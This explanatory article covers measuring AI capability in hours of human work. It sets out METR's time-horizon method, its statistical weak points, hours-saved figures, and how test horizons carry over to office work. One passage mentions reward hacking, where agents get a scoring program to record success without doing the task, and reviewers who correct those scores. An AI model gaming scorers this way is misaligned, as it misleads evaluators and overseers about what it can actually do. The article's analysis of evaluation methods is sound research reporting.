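# Human Time Saved as a Measure of AI Capability, and How It Misleads

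## What it means to measure AI in hours of human work

Researchers, companies and government statisticians often describe what artificial intelligence (AI) systems can do in units of human working time. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, publishes a chart of the length of task that successive models can complete, measured by the time a skilled person needs. OpenAI announced in September 2026 that it had built an automated "research intern". OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) defines this as a system that works under human direction and can complete clearly specified pieces of research, some of which would take a skilled researcher several days. The US Census Bureau has data on how much faster workers finish tasks with AI, according to CBS News' *How much time does AI save at work?*. Firms also announce total hours saved, such as the 16.4 million that the insurer Farmers freed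 up for its agents with AI, according to Davis's *How Farmers used AI to free up 16.4 million agent hours* (2026).

These figures are all given in hours or ratios of hours, but they measure three different things. A task-length horizon measures the difficulty of the work a system can do. A speed-up compares the time a person needs with and without AI. A figure for hours saved estimates how much labour an organisation no longer needs for the same work. People easily confuse these measures. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* describes researchers, engineers and businesspeople repeatedly posting METR's chart on social media, often suggesting that AI may soon replace a large share of knowledge workers. Those who suggest this are drawing a conclusion about labour from a chart of task difficulty.

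### Horizon, speed-up and hours saved

The task-length horizon, or time horizon, is the length of task, measured in human working time, that an AI system is predicted to complete with a stated probability, usually 50%. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*. They timed skilled people on software and research tasks, ran AI models on the same tasks, and fitted a curve to find the task length at which each model's predicted success rate falls to 50%. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a leading model of early 2025, had a horizon of about 50 minutes. The horizon of the best models had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019, an interval known as the doubling time. Citing The Information, Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that by November 2026 the best models had reached a horizon of about a working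 week, with a doubling time of 3.6 months.

Human time here indicates how difficult a task is, and it is a poor guide to how long an AI will take to do it. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns against reading the horizon as the time an agent can act on its own. An agent is an AI system that works through a task in many steps, using tools such as a web browser or a command line. On tasks they complete, agents are typically several times faster than people. *AgentTime* (2026), a study of whether agents can estimate and control their own running time, similarly notes that tests using human completion time as a proxy for difficulty do not measure an agent's awareness of its own runtime.

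An agent's running time is a poor guide to how hard a task is. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes a run in which an agent took 98 actions over 22 minutes but made only two changes to the outside world, renaming an account and sending a message to the wrong person. A long run can also be the result of repeated failures, which can stretch a job of twenty operations to eighty.

An agent's horizon does not depend on how long the agent takes or whether its work saves anyone time. One of the eight-hour tasks that Kwa and colleagues list is writing custom code for graphics processors so that a program for testing trading strategies runs thirty times faster. An agent with an eight-hour horizon might finish this task in forty minutes, or it might take two days if each trial has to wait for a free machine. If the firm would never have paid anyone to speed the program up, the agent's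 success saves nobody any time.

Measuring a speed-up requires a different kind of evidence, which comes from observing people at work. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), a pilot study, randomly assigned participants to one of two AI models and gave them eight hours of active human time to make a script for training a model run faster. People using the newer model, Fable 5, needed about 4.4 hours to reach the result that people using the older Opus 4.6 reached in eight, a speed-up of 1.8. Because the study compared two AI models, this figure does not show how either group would have done without AI, or how long a task Fable 5 could finish alone. It also does not necessarily mean that anyone stopped work early, since a participant who matched the Opus 4.6 result after 4.4 hours still had 3.6 hours to make the script faster.

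Let T₀ be the human time that a set of tasks would take without AI, and T₁ the human time that the same tasks take with it. The speed uplift, measured on the tasks a person now does, is T₀ / T₁, and the time saved is T₀ − T₁. A tenfold speed-up on a six-minute task saves 5.4 minutes, while a speed-up of only 1.25 on a forty-hour task saves eight hours. Neither expression includes the horizon, and converting between the horizon and either quantity requires more data. In a January 2026 note on the limits of the measure, one of the horizon paper's main authors at METR lists what the conversion would require: the time a person spends prompting the AI, waiting for it, checking its output and writing code by hand, for tasks of a given length and a model of a given horizon. Collecting these data requires screen recordings or detailed software logs.

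Hours saved also depend on volume and on what people do with the freed time. A tool that handles a million ten-minute requests does work that would have taken people about 167,000 hours, yet its horizon may still be only ten minutes. At Farmers, Davis reports, the servicing workload of insurance agents fell by 35% and the company cut no roles. The agents may have spent the freed hours selling policies or talking longer with customers. The total of 16.4 million hours doesn't show which, and the payroll did not shrink by that amount. Time saved on one task often goes into another. Lazer, Uslu and colleagues (2026) surveyed American adults, including 20,275 workers, for *AI and Time at Work*, and 33% of the workers said that AI saves them at least an hour a week. Where almost everyone at a workplace uses AI, 66% of workers said their employer had expected more work from them since AI became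 available, compared with 25% where only a few people use it.

### Why human time became the unit

The older measure of AI capability was the benchmark score, the percentage of a fixed set of test questions that a model answers correctly. Kwa and colleagues object that many benchmarks consist of artificial tasks, and that some contain questions chosen because current models got them wrong, which biases any comparison with people. Their main objection is that once models score near 100%, the test can no longer distinguish a good model from a better one. Models of very different strength have no useful test in common, because questions easy enough for GPT-2, a 2019 model that could barely write a coherent paragraph, are too easy to measure the ability of a model that writes whole programs. *Interpreting the METR Time Horizons Post* adds that forecasters cannot predict how future systems will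 score on tests hard enough for them, because nobody has built those tests yet.

Measuring tasks by how long they take a person puts very different tests on one scale, where models from 2019 and 2025 can both be placed. The tasks used by Kwa and colleagues start with picking out the shell script from four file names, which takes a person three seconds. Looking up a simple fact takes a minute, repairing the input files of a molecular simulation takes nine minutes, and writing a script that converts data from one format to another takes 56 minutes. The graphics-processor job takes eight hours.

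The scale is also easy to grasp. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, calls it the most useful framework for making benchmark performance intuitive. Cotra works at METR and so is not a neutral judge, but the point seems right. A reader who has never written code knows what a morning's work is, but not what a score of 71% on a programming test means.

Hours can be converted into longer units of working time or into money. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026), a study of how coding agents change the economics of software, translates horizons into a workday (8 hours), a workweek (40), a workmonth (167) and a workyear (2,000). Multiplying hours by a wage gives their value in money, which is why hours appeal to finance departments. This conversion can change the results considerably. When Lazer and colleagues valued each saved hour by household income, the 10% of workers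 whose saved time was worth the most accounted for 68% of the total value.

Hours of human work have no upper limit as a scale, unlike a test score, which stops at 100%. In practice, the supply of timed tasks limits how far the scale can be used. METR marked horizons above 16 hours as unreliable with the set of tasks it was using in May 2026, and *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) described going beyond the longest tasks then available, at about 30 hours, as difficult. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), added tasks that should take people far longer than those in the original set. The scale can therefore be extended, but at the longest lengths it relies increasingly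 on estimates of human time, since few people will sit a timed test that lasts for weeks.

Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that talk of "big leaps" or "exponential" progress requires a scale on which one more unit always means the same amount of improvement, as one more degree Celsius always means the same amount of heat, and that no measure of AI capability has this property. Although every hour is the same length, moving from one-hour tasks to two-hour tasks is not necessarily the same achievement as moving from twenty hours to forty. This is a reason not to read too much into the shape of a curve. It matters much less when human time is used to give people outside the field a rough idea of the size of job a system can handle, and for that purpose it has worked better than the scores it replaced.

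### Which person, doing which task

Every figure in human hours depends on a human baseline, which is the time skilled people took, or would take by someone's estimate, to do the same task without AI. METR gets most of its baselines by paying people to do the tasks. An office can rarely do this. Once an agent has written the quarterly summary, nobody writes it again to time the work, so the baseline is a guess.

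The guess depends heavily on who the imagined person is. Kwa and colleagues found that outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the code's maintainers to make a small number of real fixes to METR's own software. Much of this gap plausibly comes from what the paper calls context, which is information that experienced employees use but that neither the task description nor most outside experts could supply. A maintainer remembers earlier bugs in the same package, knows where to look, and knows whether the organisation would prefer a quick patch or a thorough repair. METR advises thinking of its two-hour tasks as work that a new hire or a freelancer could do in two hours.

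The measure also depends on whose time is used, because even skilled people work at different speeds. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed METR's data and calculated that a systematic error as large as the spread between individuals would raise or lower the time horizons by a factor of 2.3.

METR counts work as a single task only if it is coherent and can't be trivially split up. By this definition, a thousand one-hour mathematics problems are a one-hour task repeated a thousand times, since a thousand people could solve them side by side. Debugging a complex system is harder to divide, because each repair uncovers a new problem that makes sense only to someone who knows what has already been tried. It is therefore a mistake to measure capability by adding up hours, though the total is a reasonable measure of labour.

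### A team that reports 400 hours saved

A figure for hours saved can leave a lot unspecified. In a hypothetical case, a team gives an AI agent 100 tasks in a month, estimates that each is worth four hours of human work, and reports 400 hours saved.

The multiplication is correct, and it gives gross hours saved, which is the human time the finished tasks would have taken, with nothing subtracted. At 167 hours a month, 400 hours is the work of 2.4 full-time people, but this doesn't show that the team can spare two people. Nor does completing a hundred four-hour tasks show that the agent could handle a 400-hour project. The report can't be used to calculate a speed-up either, because it omits the time people spent working with the agent. The four-hour figure also depends on who would have done the tasks. If it is based on an outsider's time, and the team knows its own work as well as METR's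 maintainers knew theirs, the same 100 tasks would have taken the team between 22 and 80 hours. The ratio behind that estimate comes from a handful of software fixes and may not fit this team at all, but it gives an idea of how much the total can depend on whose time is counted.

A careful reader would put these questions to the 400 hours, roughly in this order:

1. If a published horizon persuaded the team that the agent could handle four-hour tasks, how did the evaluators calculate that horizon, and how precise is it?
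2. Does success on test tasks carry over to the work this team does?
3. How did the team arrive at its saving? It may have timed people, asked them, or multiplied a guess by a count.
4. How long did people spend instructing the agent, checking its work, and repairing or redoing it? Subtracting that time from the gross figure gives net hours saved.
5. Would anyone have done all 100 tasks without the agent? Task inflation is growth in the amount of work because AI made it cheap, including work that was not worth doing before. Value uplift allows for such changes: it is how many times more valuable a person's output is with AI.
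6. How much damage do the agent's mistakes do? Error severity is the size of the harm or repair cost, as distinct from how often errors occur. Multiplying the probability of each kind of error by its cost, and summing over all kinds, gives the expected loss.
7. Can the team still do and judge this work itself after a year or two? Deskilling is the loss of that ability once AI takes over the practice, and it includes skills that beginners never acquire.
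8. Do hours of human work indicate how dangerous the agent could be, in the wrong hands or out of control?
9. Would a measure other than human time answer the manager's question better?

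## How a task-length horizon is calculated and how precise it is

METR first estimates a horizon for each AI model from its successes and failures on tasks that take humans a known amount of time. It then plots the horizons of the leading models against their release dates and fits a line, whose slope gives the doubling time. The first step involves many choices that could reasonably have been different, and the estimate for a single model can easily be wrong by a factor of two. But most of these errors shift all the models' horizons in the same direction, so they affect the doubling time much less.

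### From a list of tasks to a curve

Time Horizon 1.1, which METR introduced in January 2026, has 228 tasks, mainly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR designs the tasks to be self-contained, with results that a program can score. Because some tasks closely resemble each other, METR sorts them into 79 families and divides each task's weight by the square root of its family's size. A task in a family of nine counts a third as much as a task on its own.

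METR then pays skilled people to attempt the tasks and times them. They have about five years of relevant experience on average and generally get the same instructions and tools as the AI. Each task typically gets about four attempts. METR drops the failed ones and takes the geometric mean of the successful times, which is calculated by multiplying all the times together and taking the nth root, where n is the number of successful attempts. If three people succeed in one, two and eight hours, the geometric mean is about 2.5 hours, while the ordinary average is about 3.7. The geometric mean suits a scale measured in doublings, and one very slow person affects it less than the ordinary average.

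To test a model, METR first uses a small practice set to choose a scaffold, the software that gives the model its tools and manages its steps. The agent then tries each task six times, for about 1,000 runs in total. Reviewers look for reward hacking, where an agent gets the scoring program to record a success without doing the task, and correct any affected scores. They also check that the agent did not fail only because it reached its text limit.

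These results go into a logistic regression, which predicts the chance of success from the length of the task:

log-odds of success = b × (log₂ horizon − log₂ task length)

The log-odds is the natural logarithm of the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. It is zero when the two are equal, so the predicted success rate is exactly 50% for a task as long as the horizon. The number b is the steepness of the curve, or how much the log-odds falls each time the task doubles in length. The regression picks the horizon and the b that best fit the recorded successes and failures. For an AI with a four-hour horizon and b = 0.6, the formula gives these predictions:

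| Human time for the task | Predicted success |
|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 92% |
| 1 hour | 77% |
| 2 hours | 65% |
| 4 hours | 50% |
| 8 hours | 35% |
| 16 hours | 23% |
| 40 hours | 12% |

The horizon is therefore one point on a curve of success rates that fall gradually as tasks get longer. An AI with a four-hour horizon fails almost a quarter of one-hour tasks and completes about one in eight tasks that would take a person a week.

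The 80% horizon comes from the same curve. At 80% success the odds are four to one, and the natural logarithm of 4 is 1.386. Dividing by 0.6 gives 2.31, so the 80% horizon is 2.31 doublings shorter than the 50% horizon. Since 2 to the power 2.31 is about 5, it is about a fifth of four hours, or 48 minutes. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) gives the general rule as h × (1/4)^(1/β), where h is the 50% horizon. β is measured per unit of the natural logarithm of task length and b is measured per doubling, so a b of 0.6 corresponds to a β of about 0.87 and gives the same answer.

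Real models show gaps of about this size. When OpenAI released GPT-5, *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) noted that METR put the model's 50% horizon at 2 hours 17 minutes and its 80% horizon at 25 minutes. These figures imply a b of a little under 0.6. The 80% horizon is the relevant one for a company that needs an agent to be right four times out of five, but news reports usually give the 50% horizon.

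The 80% figure is also less reliable, because it depends heavily on b. With the same four-hour horizon, a b of 0.4 would put the 80% horizon at 22 minutes, and a b of 0.8 would put it at 72. METR's *Time horizon limitations* (2026) explains that a curve with only two parameters cannot fit short and long tasks separately, so better results on very long tasks can lower the 80% horizon. If a new model matches its predecessor on short tasks and beats it on long ones, the fitted curve becomes flatter. The 50% horizon might rise from four hours to five while b falls from 0.6 to 0.45. The 80% horizon would then drop from 48 minutes to about 35, even though the model got no worse at any task length. METR describes the 80% horizon as something of an afterthought, added as a check on the main result. It doesn't publish a 99% horizon, because that would need many more very short tasks.

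### What a 50% chance means

A 50% success rate at a given task length could mean that the AI has an even chance on every task, or that it always completes half of them and always fails the other half. METR says the actual pattern is between these two. On tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

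The same pattern appears in METR's data on 26 AI systems, which Drew Nguyen and William Fithian, statisticians at the University of California, Berkeley, reanalysed in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*. When one AI attempted the same task repeatedly, its runs either all succeeded or all failed in 83% of cases. If the runs were independent, that share should have been about 60%.

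This makes retrying less useful than a 50% success rate suggests. If every run were a separate coin toss, an agent would complete 75% of tasks within two attempts. If a third of the tasks are certain successes, a third are certain failures and the rest are coin tosses, it would complete about 58%. The pattern also limits the precision of the horizon, because six runs on one task provide much less information than single runs on six different tasks, so extra runs can't make up for a short task list.

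Suppose the team reporting 400 hours saved had chosen its agent because of a published four-hour horizon. On 100 four-hour tasks like METR's, the curve predicts about 50 successes, so the team could not assume from the horizon that all 100 results were sound and would have to count how many were. It could also expect the failures to cluster in certain kinds of task, which it could then stop giving to the agent.

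### Errors in the human times

The regression treats each task's length as exactly known, although the estimate often comes from a few attempts by people unfamiliar with the project. METR says its times probably overstate how long an expert would need, because its contractors lack context. The contractors who were much slower than the maintainers of METR's own software also lacked context. If the times are too long, the horizons are too long as well, at least when read as the time experienced staff would need.

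Leaving out failed attempts has the opposite effect. Suppose four people try a task. Two finish, in three and five hours, and the other two give up after ten. METR would record a length of 3.9 hours, the geometric mean of three and five. But half the group hadn't finished after ten hours, so a typical contractor must need more than 3.9. More people give up on harder tasks, so the recorded time increasingly reflects only the fastest or luckiest people.

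For some tasks, METR has no usable human timings because too few people succeeded or the task was too long for anyone to do in full. It uses an expert's estimate instead. Nguyen and Fithian find that 29% of the 228 tasks rely on such estimates. The share is much higher among the longest tasks, which matter most for the newest models. According to METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more had measured human times.

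On November 29, 2026, ErnestScribbler published a reanalysis on the discussion forum LessWrong that put numbers on several of these problems. The original method enters one fixed time per task. The reanalysis allowed for the uncertainty in each time and carried it through to the horizons and the doubling time. It found that:

- random uncertainty in the human times widens the confidence intervals of the horizons by 14%;
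- taking failed human attempts into account raises the horizons by 28 to 47%, which would turn a four-hour horizon into one of roughly five to six hours;
- a systematic error the size of the spread between individuals has a much larger effect, a factor of 2.3 either way;
- the doubling time moves by less than 10% in every variation.

The first and third results differ so much because random errors largely cancel out over many tasks, while a systematic error affects every task in the same way. If METR's contractors as a group were slower than the people a reader has in mind, timing the same contractors on more tasks would not correct the bias. If the horizon could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, an AI with a nominal four-hour horizon and b = 0.6 might complete anywhere from 33% to 67% of four-hour tasks.

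ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR gave the harder tasks to stronger people. If it did, METR's time estimates would be too low for an average contractor on long tasks but about right on short ones. The newest models' horizons would then be too low and older models' roughly correct, so the true doubling time would be shorter than the published one. METR has the data that could settle this, and ErnestScribbler has asked for it.

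### Why equal multiples do not mean equal progress

The regression also assumes that every doubling of human time makes a task harder for an AI by the same amount. Going from 3 minutes to 30 would then add as much difficulty as going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, since both are tenfold increases.

Nguyen and Fithian tested the assumption with item response theory, the statistical method behind many standardised exams. The method estimates the difficulty of each question and the ability of each examinee together, based on who answers which questions correctly. Nguyen and Fithian treated the tasks as questions and the AI systems as examinees, so they estimated each task's difficulty from which systems completed it. They then plotted difficulty against human time. Instead of assuming a straight line, they fitted a spline, a flexible curve, and required only that it never slope downwards.

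Over most of the range, the difficulty of METR's tasks for AI rose fairly steadily with the time they took humans, but it was nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes.

Where difficulty barely rises with task length, a small improvement in an AI's success rate can greatly lengthen its horizon. In an extreme case, all tasks between 3 and 30 minutes would be equally difficult. An AI that succeeded at 49% of them would have a horizon just under 3 minutes, and raising its success rate to 51% would push the horizon past 30 minutes. The chart would show a tenfold jump, but a user would see only two more successes in every hundred tasks. Where difficulty rises steeply with task length, the same jump requires a large improvement in success rates. Nguyen and Fithian conclude that going from 3 to 30 minutes was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, and that the step from a 4-minute to a 15-minute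 horizon may have been quite small.

To test whether the flat stretch is real, they split the task families into five groups, fitted the curves on four and predicted the results on the fifth, rotating through all five. Their two models beat the straight-line version on all 12 accuracy measures they used. The improvement came largely from systems with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes, mostly from the period around GPT-4, and some of the revised horizons for these systems fall outside METR's 95% confidence intervals. For the strongest systems, the three methods give almost the same curves.

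Accounting for the flat stretch therefore makes progress around 2023 and 2024 look less dramatic, but the recent readings still hold. The finding also supports Lewis's warning that a step on a measure of AI need not correspond to an equal step in capability. Nguyen and Fithian see no reason in principle why difficulty should keep rising steadily beyond the longest tasks in the data, which take about 30 hours. Difficulty may level off again there, and horizons would then rise sharply without much improvement in the systems. If difficulty instead rose steeply, real improvement would look like stagnation.

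### Running out of difficult tasks

METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) explains that most of the tasks behind the original 2025 measurements took people eight hours or less. Those tasks were long enough for Kwa and colleagues, whose best model had a horizon of under an hour. Within a year, models were completing so many of them that METR had trouble telling how good the models were, a problem researchers call saturation.

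Saturation shows up first in the confidence intervals. METR calculates these with a bootstrap, which imitates drawing a different set of tasks. A computer draws task families at random from the list, with repeats allowed, then tasks within those families, then attempts at those tasks. It fits the curve again and records the horizon. After many repetitions, the middle 95% of the recorded horizons form the interval. If a model's horizon depends on a few very long tasks, some draws will leave most of them out, so the recorded horizons will vary widely.

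Near the 50% point, a curve with b = 0.6 drops by about 15 percentage points for each doubling of task length. Misjudging the success rate there by 10 points moves the horizon by a factor of 1.6. A success rate estimated from 20 tasks alone has a standard error of about 11 points, so a 10-point error is common.

Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, released in late 2025, had a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes under the original task list. A comment under shash42's *How to game the METR plot* (2025) points out that the 95% interval for this estimate ran from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes, or from roughly a morning's work to half a week's.

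METR responded in January 2026 with version 1.1, which added longer tasks and, as *METR Time Horizons* notes, removed some flawed ones. METR reports that the new list cut the upper end of the interval for Opus 4.5 from more than four times the central estimate to 2.3 times. The interval widened again in February, when METR measured Claude Opus 4.6, released two and a half months after Opus 4.5, at about 12 hours. Cotra gives the interval as 5.3 to 66 hours and advises against taking the specific number literally. The list contained 19 software engineering tasks of more than eight hours. Cotra reports that Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time, four of them reliably, which left five tasks it never solved to show where its limits were.

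With so little data on the longest tasks, statistical details can noticeably change the estimates. Until March 3, 2026, METR's regression contained an unintended penalty term, which pulls estimates towards moderate values. METR reports that removing it lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20% and changed those of earlier models less.

METR first warned about horizons above 16 hours on May 8, 2026, when it added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to the chart. A reading of 20 or 40 hours from this version of the chart is best understood as "more than about 16". The chart does not support a comparison between two models that are both above 16 hours, even if one reading is twice the other.

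### Why the trend is sturdier than any single reading

The doubling time depends on the ratios between horizons. If every human time on METR's list were double its true value, every horizon would be doubled too, and the ratios would stay the same. Correcting the times would shift the trend line down by one doubling on a logarithmic chart without changing its slope. This is why the doubling time changed by less than 10% in ErnestScribbler's reanalysis while the horizons changed by a factor of 2.3.

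If every horizon estimate is off by the same factor, the forecast date for reaching a given horizon shifts, but not by much when growth is fast. A factor of 2.3 is 1.2 doublings, so if the horizon doubles every four months, a forecast of when AI will handle month-long tasks would be off by about five months. Even a tenfold error would shift the date by about 13 months.

The method does not force the trend to be exponential. As Nguyen and Fithian point out, METR fits the horizons without using release dates, which it adds only when it draws the chart. The trend could therefore have turned out flat or irregular, and the two statisticians do not dispute the exponential growth that appeared. The logistic curve used in the first stage doesn't produce that growth either, since other reasonable curves give the same trend.

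The doubling time has still shortened. It was seven months over the whole period from 2019 to early 2025, which corresponds to growth by a factor of 3.3 per year. According to *METR Time Horizons*, METR noted in 2025 that the pace might have quickened in 2024, to one doubling every three to five months, but only six data points supported this. Models released since then have confirmed the faster pace, and the version 1.1 data give a doubling time of about four months, or growth by a factor of eight per year. METR also found the trend somewhat sensitive to which tasks are on the list. The choices that ErnestScribbler varied could explain a change from four months to 3.7, but not one from seven months to four.

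The trend is also more reliable as a description of the past than as a forecast. METR found that exponential growth fitted the data up to March 2025 much better than a straight line or a hyperbola, a curve that rises towards infinity at a finite date. Moss (2026), in *(Updated) METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*, fitted four plausible growth curves to the version 1.1 data and found that they matched it about equally well. The curves gave very different forecasts, despite being similar over the years already measured. Moss also considers the published 80% horizons wrong by an order of magnitude, a more serious criticism than METR's own remark that they were an afterthought.

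A curve that levels off is especially hard to rule out because its early part looks just like an exponential. METR notes that at that stage, small differences in the data would lead to very different estimates of the ceiling. The chart provides good evidence that horizons have been growing exponentially, but hardly any about when that will stop.

### The November 2026 update

METR published new measurements on November 20, 2026. Kinniment and colleagues tested publicly available models for abilities that could speed up AI research and development, and their title says these abilities are improving rapidly and "getting harder to measure". METR added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones because its previous tasks could no longer separate the leading models.

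Growth continued on the longer scale. Faisal reports a doubling time of 3.6 months, which means a tenfold increase in a year. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra is among the models with a horizon of about a working week.

These two numbers fit the older measurements well. The best model in the March 2025 paper had a horizon of about 50 minutes. A 40-hour working week is 48 times as long, or 5.6 doublings, which over the twenty months between the two publications gives one doubling every 3.6 months. If the 2025 reading were correct but the 40-hour reading were wrong by a factor of 2.3, the doubling time would be 4.6 months with a shorter true horizon or 2.9 months with a longer one. This calculation uses only two models and assigns all the error to one of them, but even 4.6 months is well below the original paper's doubling time of seven months. The 3.6-month figure is only about 10% below the earlier estimate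 of about four months, and the task list also changed, so the difference is too small to show that progress has sped up again.

The one-week horizon deserves more caution than the doubling time. It relies on tasks that few people, if any, have been timed doing, and it lies beyond the range in which Nguyen and Fithian could check whether longer tasks are steadily harder for AI.

In the update, METR also tested the models on work that calls for judgment, which task length does not capture. The aim was again to study the automation of AI research. Newsroom America, drawing on MIT Technology Review, describes two of these tasks. In one, the models had to design new evaluations of AI systems. METR's researchers scored the evaluations and considered none of them useful. In the other, the models had to score philosophical arguments, and they did worse than people.

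Designing an evaluation is routine work at METR and can take a week or less, so task length does not easily explain why the models fail at it. A likelier reason is how companies train them. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful attempts, has driven much of the progress in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer. It is harder to apply where success is ill-defined or takes months to confirm, as in choosing a research direction. The tasks that METR can score automatically are largely those that companies can train on, so a horizon measured on them is likely to be longer than one measured on work that only an experienced person can judge.

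## Does the horizon carry over from test suites to real work?

A horizon measured on METR's tasks usually overstates how long a job an agent can finish alone at work, and by how much depends heavily on the kind of work. If a model has a 40-hour horizon, like the best ones in November 2026, and a success curve of ordinary steepness (b = 0.6), it should complete about 90% of the tasks that take a person two to four hours. OpenAI estimates that in October its agents completed 46% of such tasks for its researchers without help. Part of this gap exists because agents really do perform worse outside the test. The rest may come from differences in how each organisation chose its tasks, defined success and estimated human time.

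### What test tasks leave out

METR warns that an eight-hour horizon does not mean AI can automate all jobs, because most jobs do not consist of well-defined tasks. The horizon is also based on the slower times of outsiders and on tasks from a narrow range of subjects.

An agent that does very well on a test task could still make no progress on the real version. Suppose a company asks an agent to find out why a customer's invoice is wrong. A test version would include the contract, the pricing rules and a correct total for scoring. At work, the discount that explains the error may exist only in an email from a sales manager who has since left, and someone has to ask the customer which invoice they mean. Whether a refund is a good outcome depends on how much the company wants to keep the customer, and the company may not have decided that yet.

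Even when a program can score the work, work that passes may not be usable. When METR compared automatic scoring of software with human judgment in 2025, it found that agents' code could pass the tests and still not be ready to use. In a second comparison in March 2026, it found that maintainers would not merge some code changes that had passed. Tests check only the behaviour that their author thought to specify, but maintainers also care whether they can understand a change and whether it fits the rest of the code. Software is a favourable case for automatic scoring because programmers write tests anyway. No program exists to score work like the judgment tasks that Kinniment and colleagues gave to models.

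### Horizons in other kinds of work

The original horizon paper used three sets of software and research tasks. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) calls this narrow range an important limitation and compares horizons across nine domains. Horizons again grew exponentially, but their lengths were very different. The best models of mid-2025 had roughly similar horizons on software, mathematics contests and science questions, with the software horizon at about an hour and a half. On tests of operating a computer through its windows and menus, early results put the horizon about 100 times lower, at roughly a minute.

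*Where's my ten minute AGI* describes one of these computer-use tests, OSWorld. People took a median of 112 seconds per task and succeeded about 73% of the time, while the best AI systems at the time scored a little over 40%. Models have improved since, but these scores show that a system with a horizon of more than an hour on one kind of task can fail most two-minute tasks of another kind. Conversely, AI systems can quickly find information in texts that would take most people days to read.

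This happens because the unit is human time. Reading a thousand pages takes days because people read slowly, and clicking the right button takes a second because people see well. Neither time is a good guide to how hard the job is for a machine. METR expects horizons to range over several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable tasks. A company therefore can't use a horizon measured on software as even a rough estimate for bookkeeping or customer service.

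### When task length hardly predicts success

In ordinary office work, how long a task takes a person may not even be a good guide to whether an AI will fail it. The broadest evidence comes from *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* by Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026). They started from O\*NET, the US Department of Labor's catalogue of the tasks in each occupation, and kept those on which GPT-4 estimated that a language model could save at least 10% of the time. They collected 12,078 examples covering 6,648 of these tasks and had five models from a pool of 41 answer each example. People with experience of the job then rated each answer from 1 to 9 by how a manager would view it. A rating of 7 or more means the manager would accept the answer without edits.

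Success fell only slightly as tasks got longer. Making a task ten times longer lowered the log-odds of success by 0.27, which takes a success rate of 60% down to about 53%. In 11 of the 22 job families, there was no statistically significant relationship between length and success. Mertens and colleagues also estimated the slope from Kwa and colleagues' data, where the log-odds fell by 1.08, which takes 60% down to 34%.

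The kind of job affected success more than the length of the task did. Models produced acceptable answers for 69% of tasks involving text in installation, maintenance and repair, and for 49.8% of those in legal work. On the study's average slope, a task would have to become a thousand times longer for success to fall by that much.

When the curve is flat, the horizon depends heavily on the success rate chosen. In the earlier example with b = 0.6, the 50% horizon was about five times the 80% horizon. With the slope that Mertens and colleagues found, it would be more than 100,000 times as long. In the spring of 2024, the best models in their study succeeded on 60% of tasks lasting an hour and a half. But the best models' predicted horizon at 80% success never rose above about five minutes during the study, which ran to the third quarter of 2025.

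Doubling times are just as misleading in this study. The feasible task length doubled every 2.7 months, faster than on METR's chart, but success rates rose by only 8 to 10 percentage points per year. As on the flat stretch in METR's data, a slight improvement in success rates produces a large jump in feasible task length. Mertens and colleagues therefore prefer to measure progress by the change in success rates, which is also the better measure for anyone deciding whether to hand a particular kind of work to AI.

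Mertens and colleagues tested several explanations for why the curve is so much flatter than METR's. METR's list includes tasks of a few seconds that almost every model gets right, but removing the shortest tasks from the data of Kwa and colleagues only changed the slope from −1.08 to −0.99. Errors in the reported task lengths would also flatten the curve, but the median error would have to be a factor of 5.5 to explain the whole difference. Computer and mathematical jobs had a slope of −0.29, close to the average, so the difference isn't simply between software and other work. Mertens and colleagues think a more important reason is that METR's tasks tend to have one determinate answer, such as the location of a bug, while much office work is open-ended.

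The study's format probably also contributes to the flat curve. Each prompt had to contain all the information needed, and the models had to answer in no more than 700 words. This excludes work that involves opening files, using other software or going back and forth with colleagues. An early mistake in a long software project can ruin everything built on it, but a one-page memo leaves few chances for this, even if a person would need two days to write it. The flat curve is good evidence that human time predicts success poorly for self-contained written work, but it doesn't show that an agent can run a week-long project almost as reliably as a half-day one.

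The ratings also show that the success rate depends heavily on the standard. Averaged over all the models, 60% of answers were acceptable, 49.7% were at least as good as an average worker's, and 27% were better. An automatic test normally has a single pass mark, and a horizon based on that test uses the same mark. For a firm that needs better work than the mark requires, the same model would have a shorter horizon on the same tasks.

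### What happens inside OpenAI and Google

AI companies can observe agents on real work that closely resembles METR's tasks, because their own researchers use agents for programming and experiments all day. OpenAI published its first figures in September 2026. It took tasks from researchers' sessions with coding agents and used an AI classifier to judge whether the agent had succeeded, leaving out tasks whose outcome was uncertain. It then grouped the tasks by the estimated time a human would need. Success rates generally rose between January and July, but over half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours had involved at least one human intervention, so the success rate without help was less than half the overall rate.

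OpenAI's second report, in November, used an updated method. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives its estimates of how often agents finished without human intervention:

| Estimated human time | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

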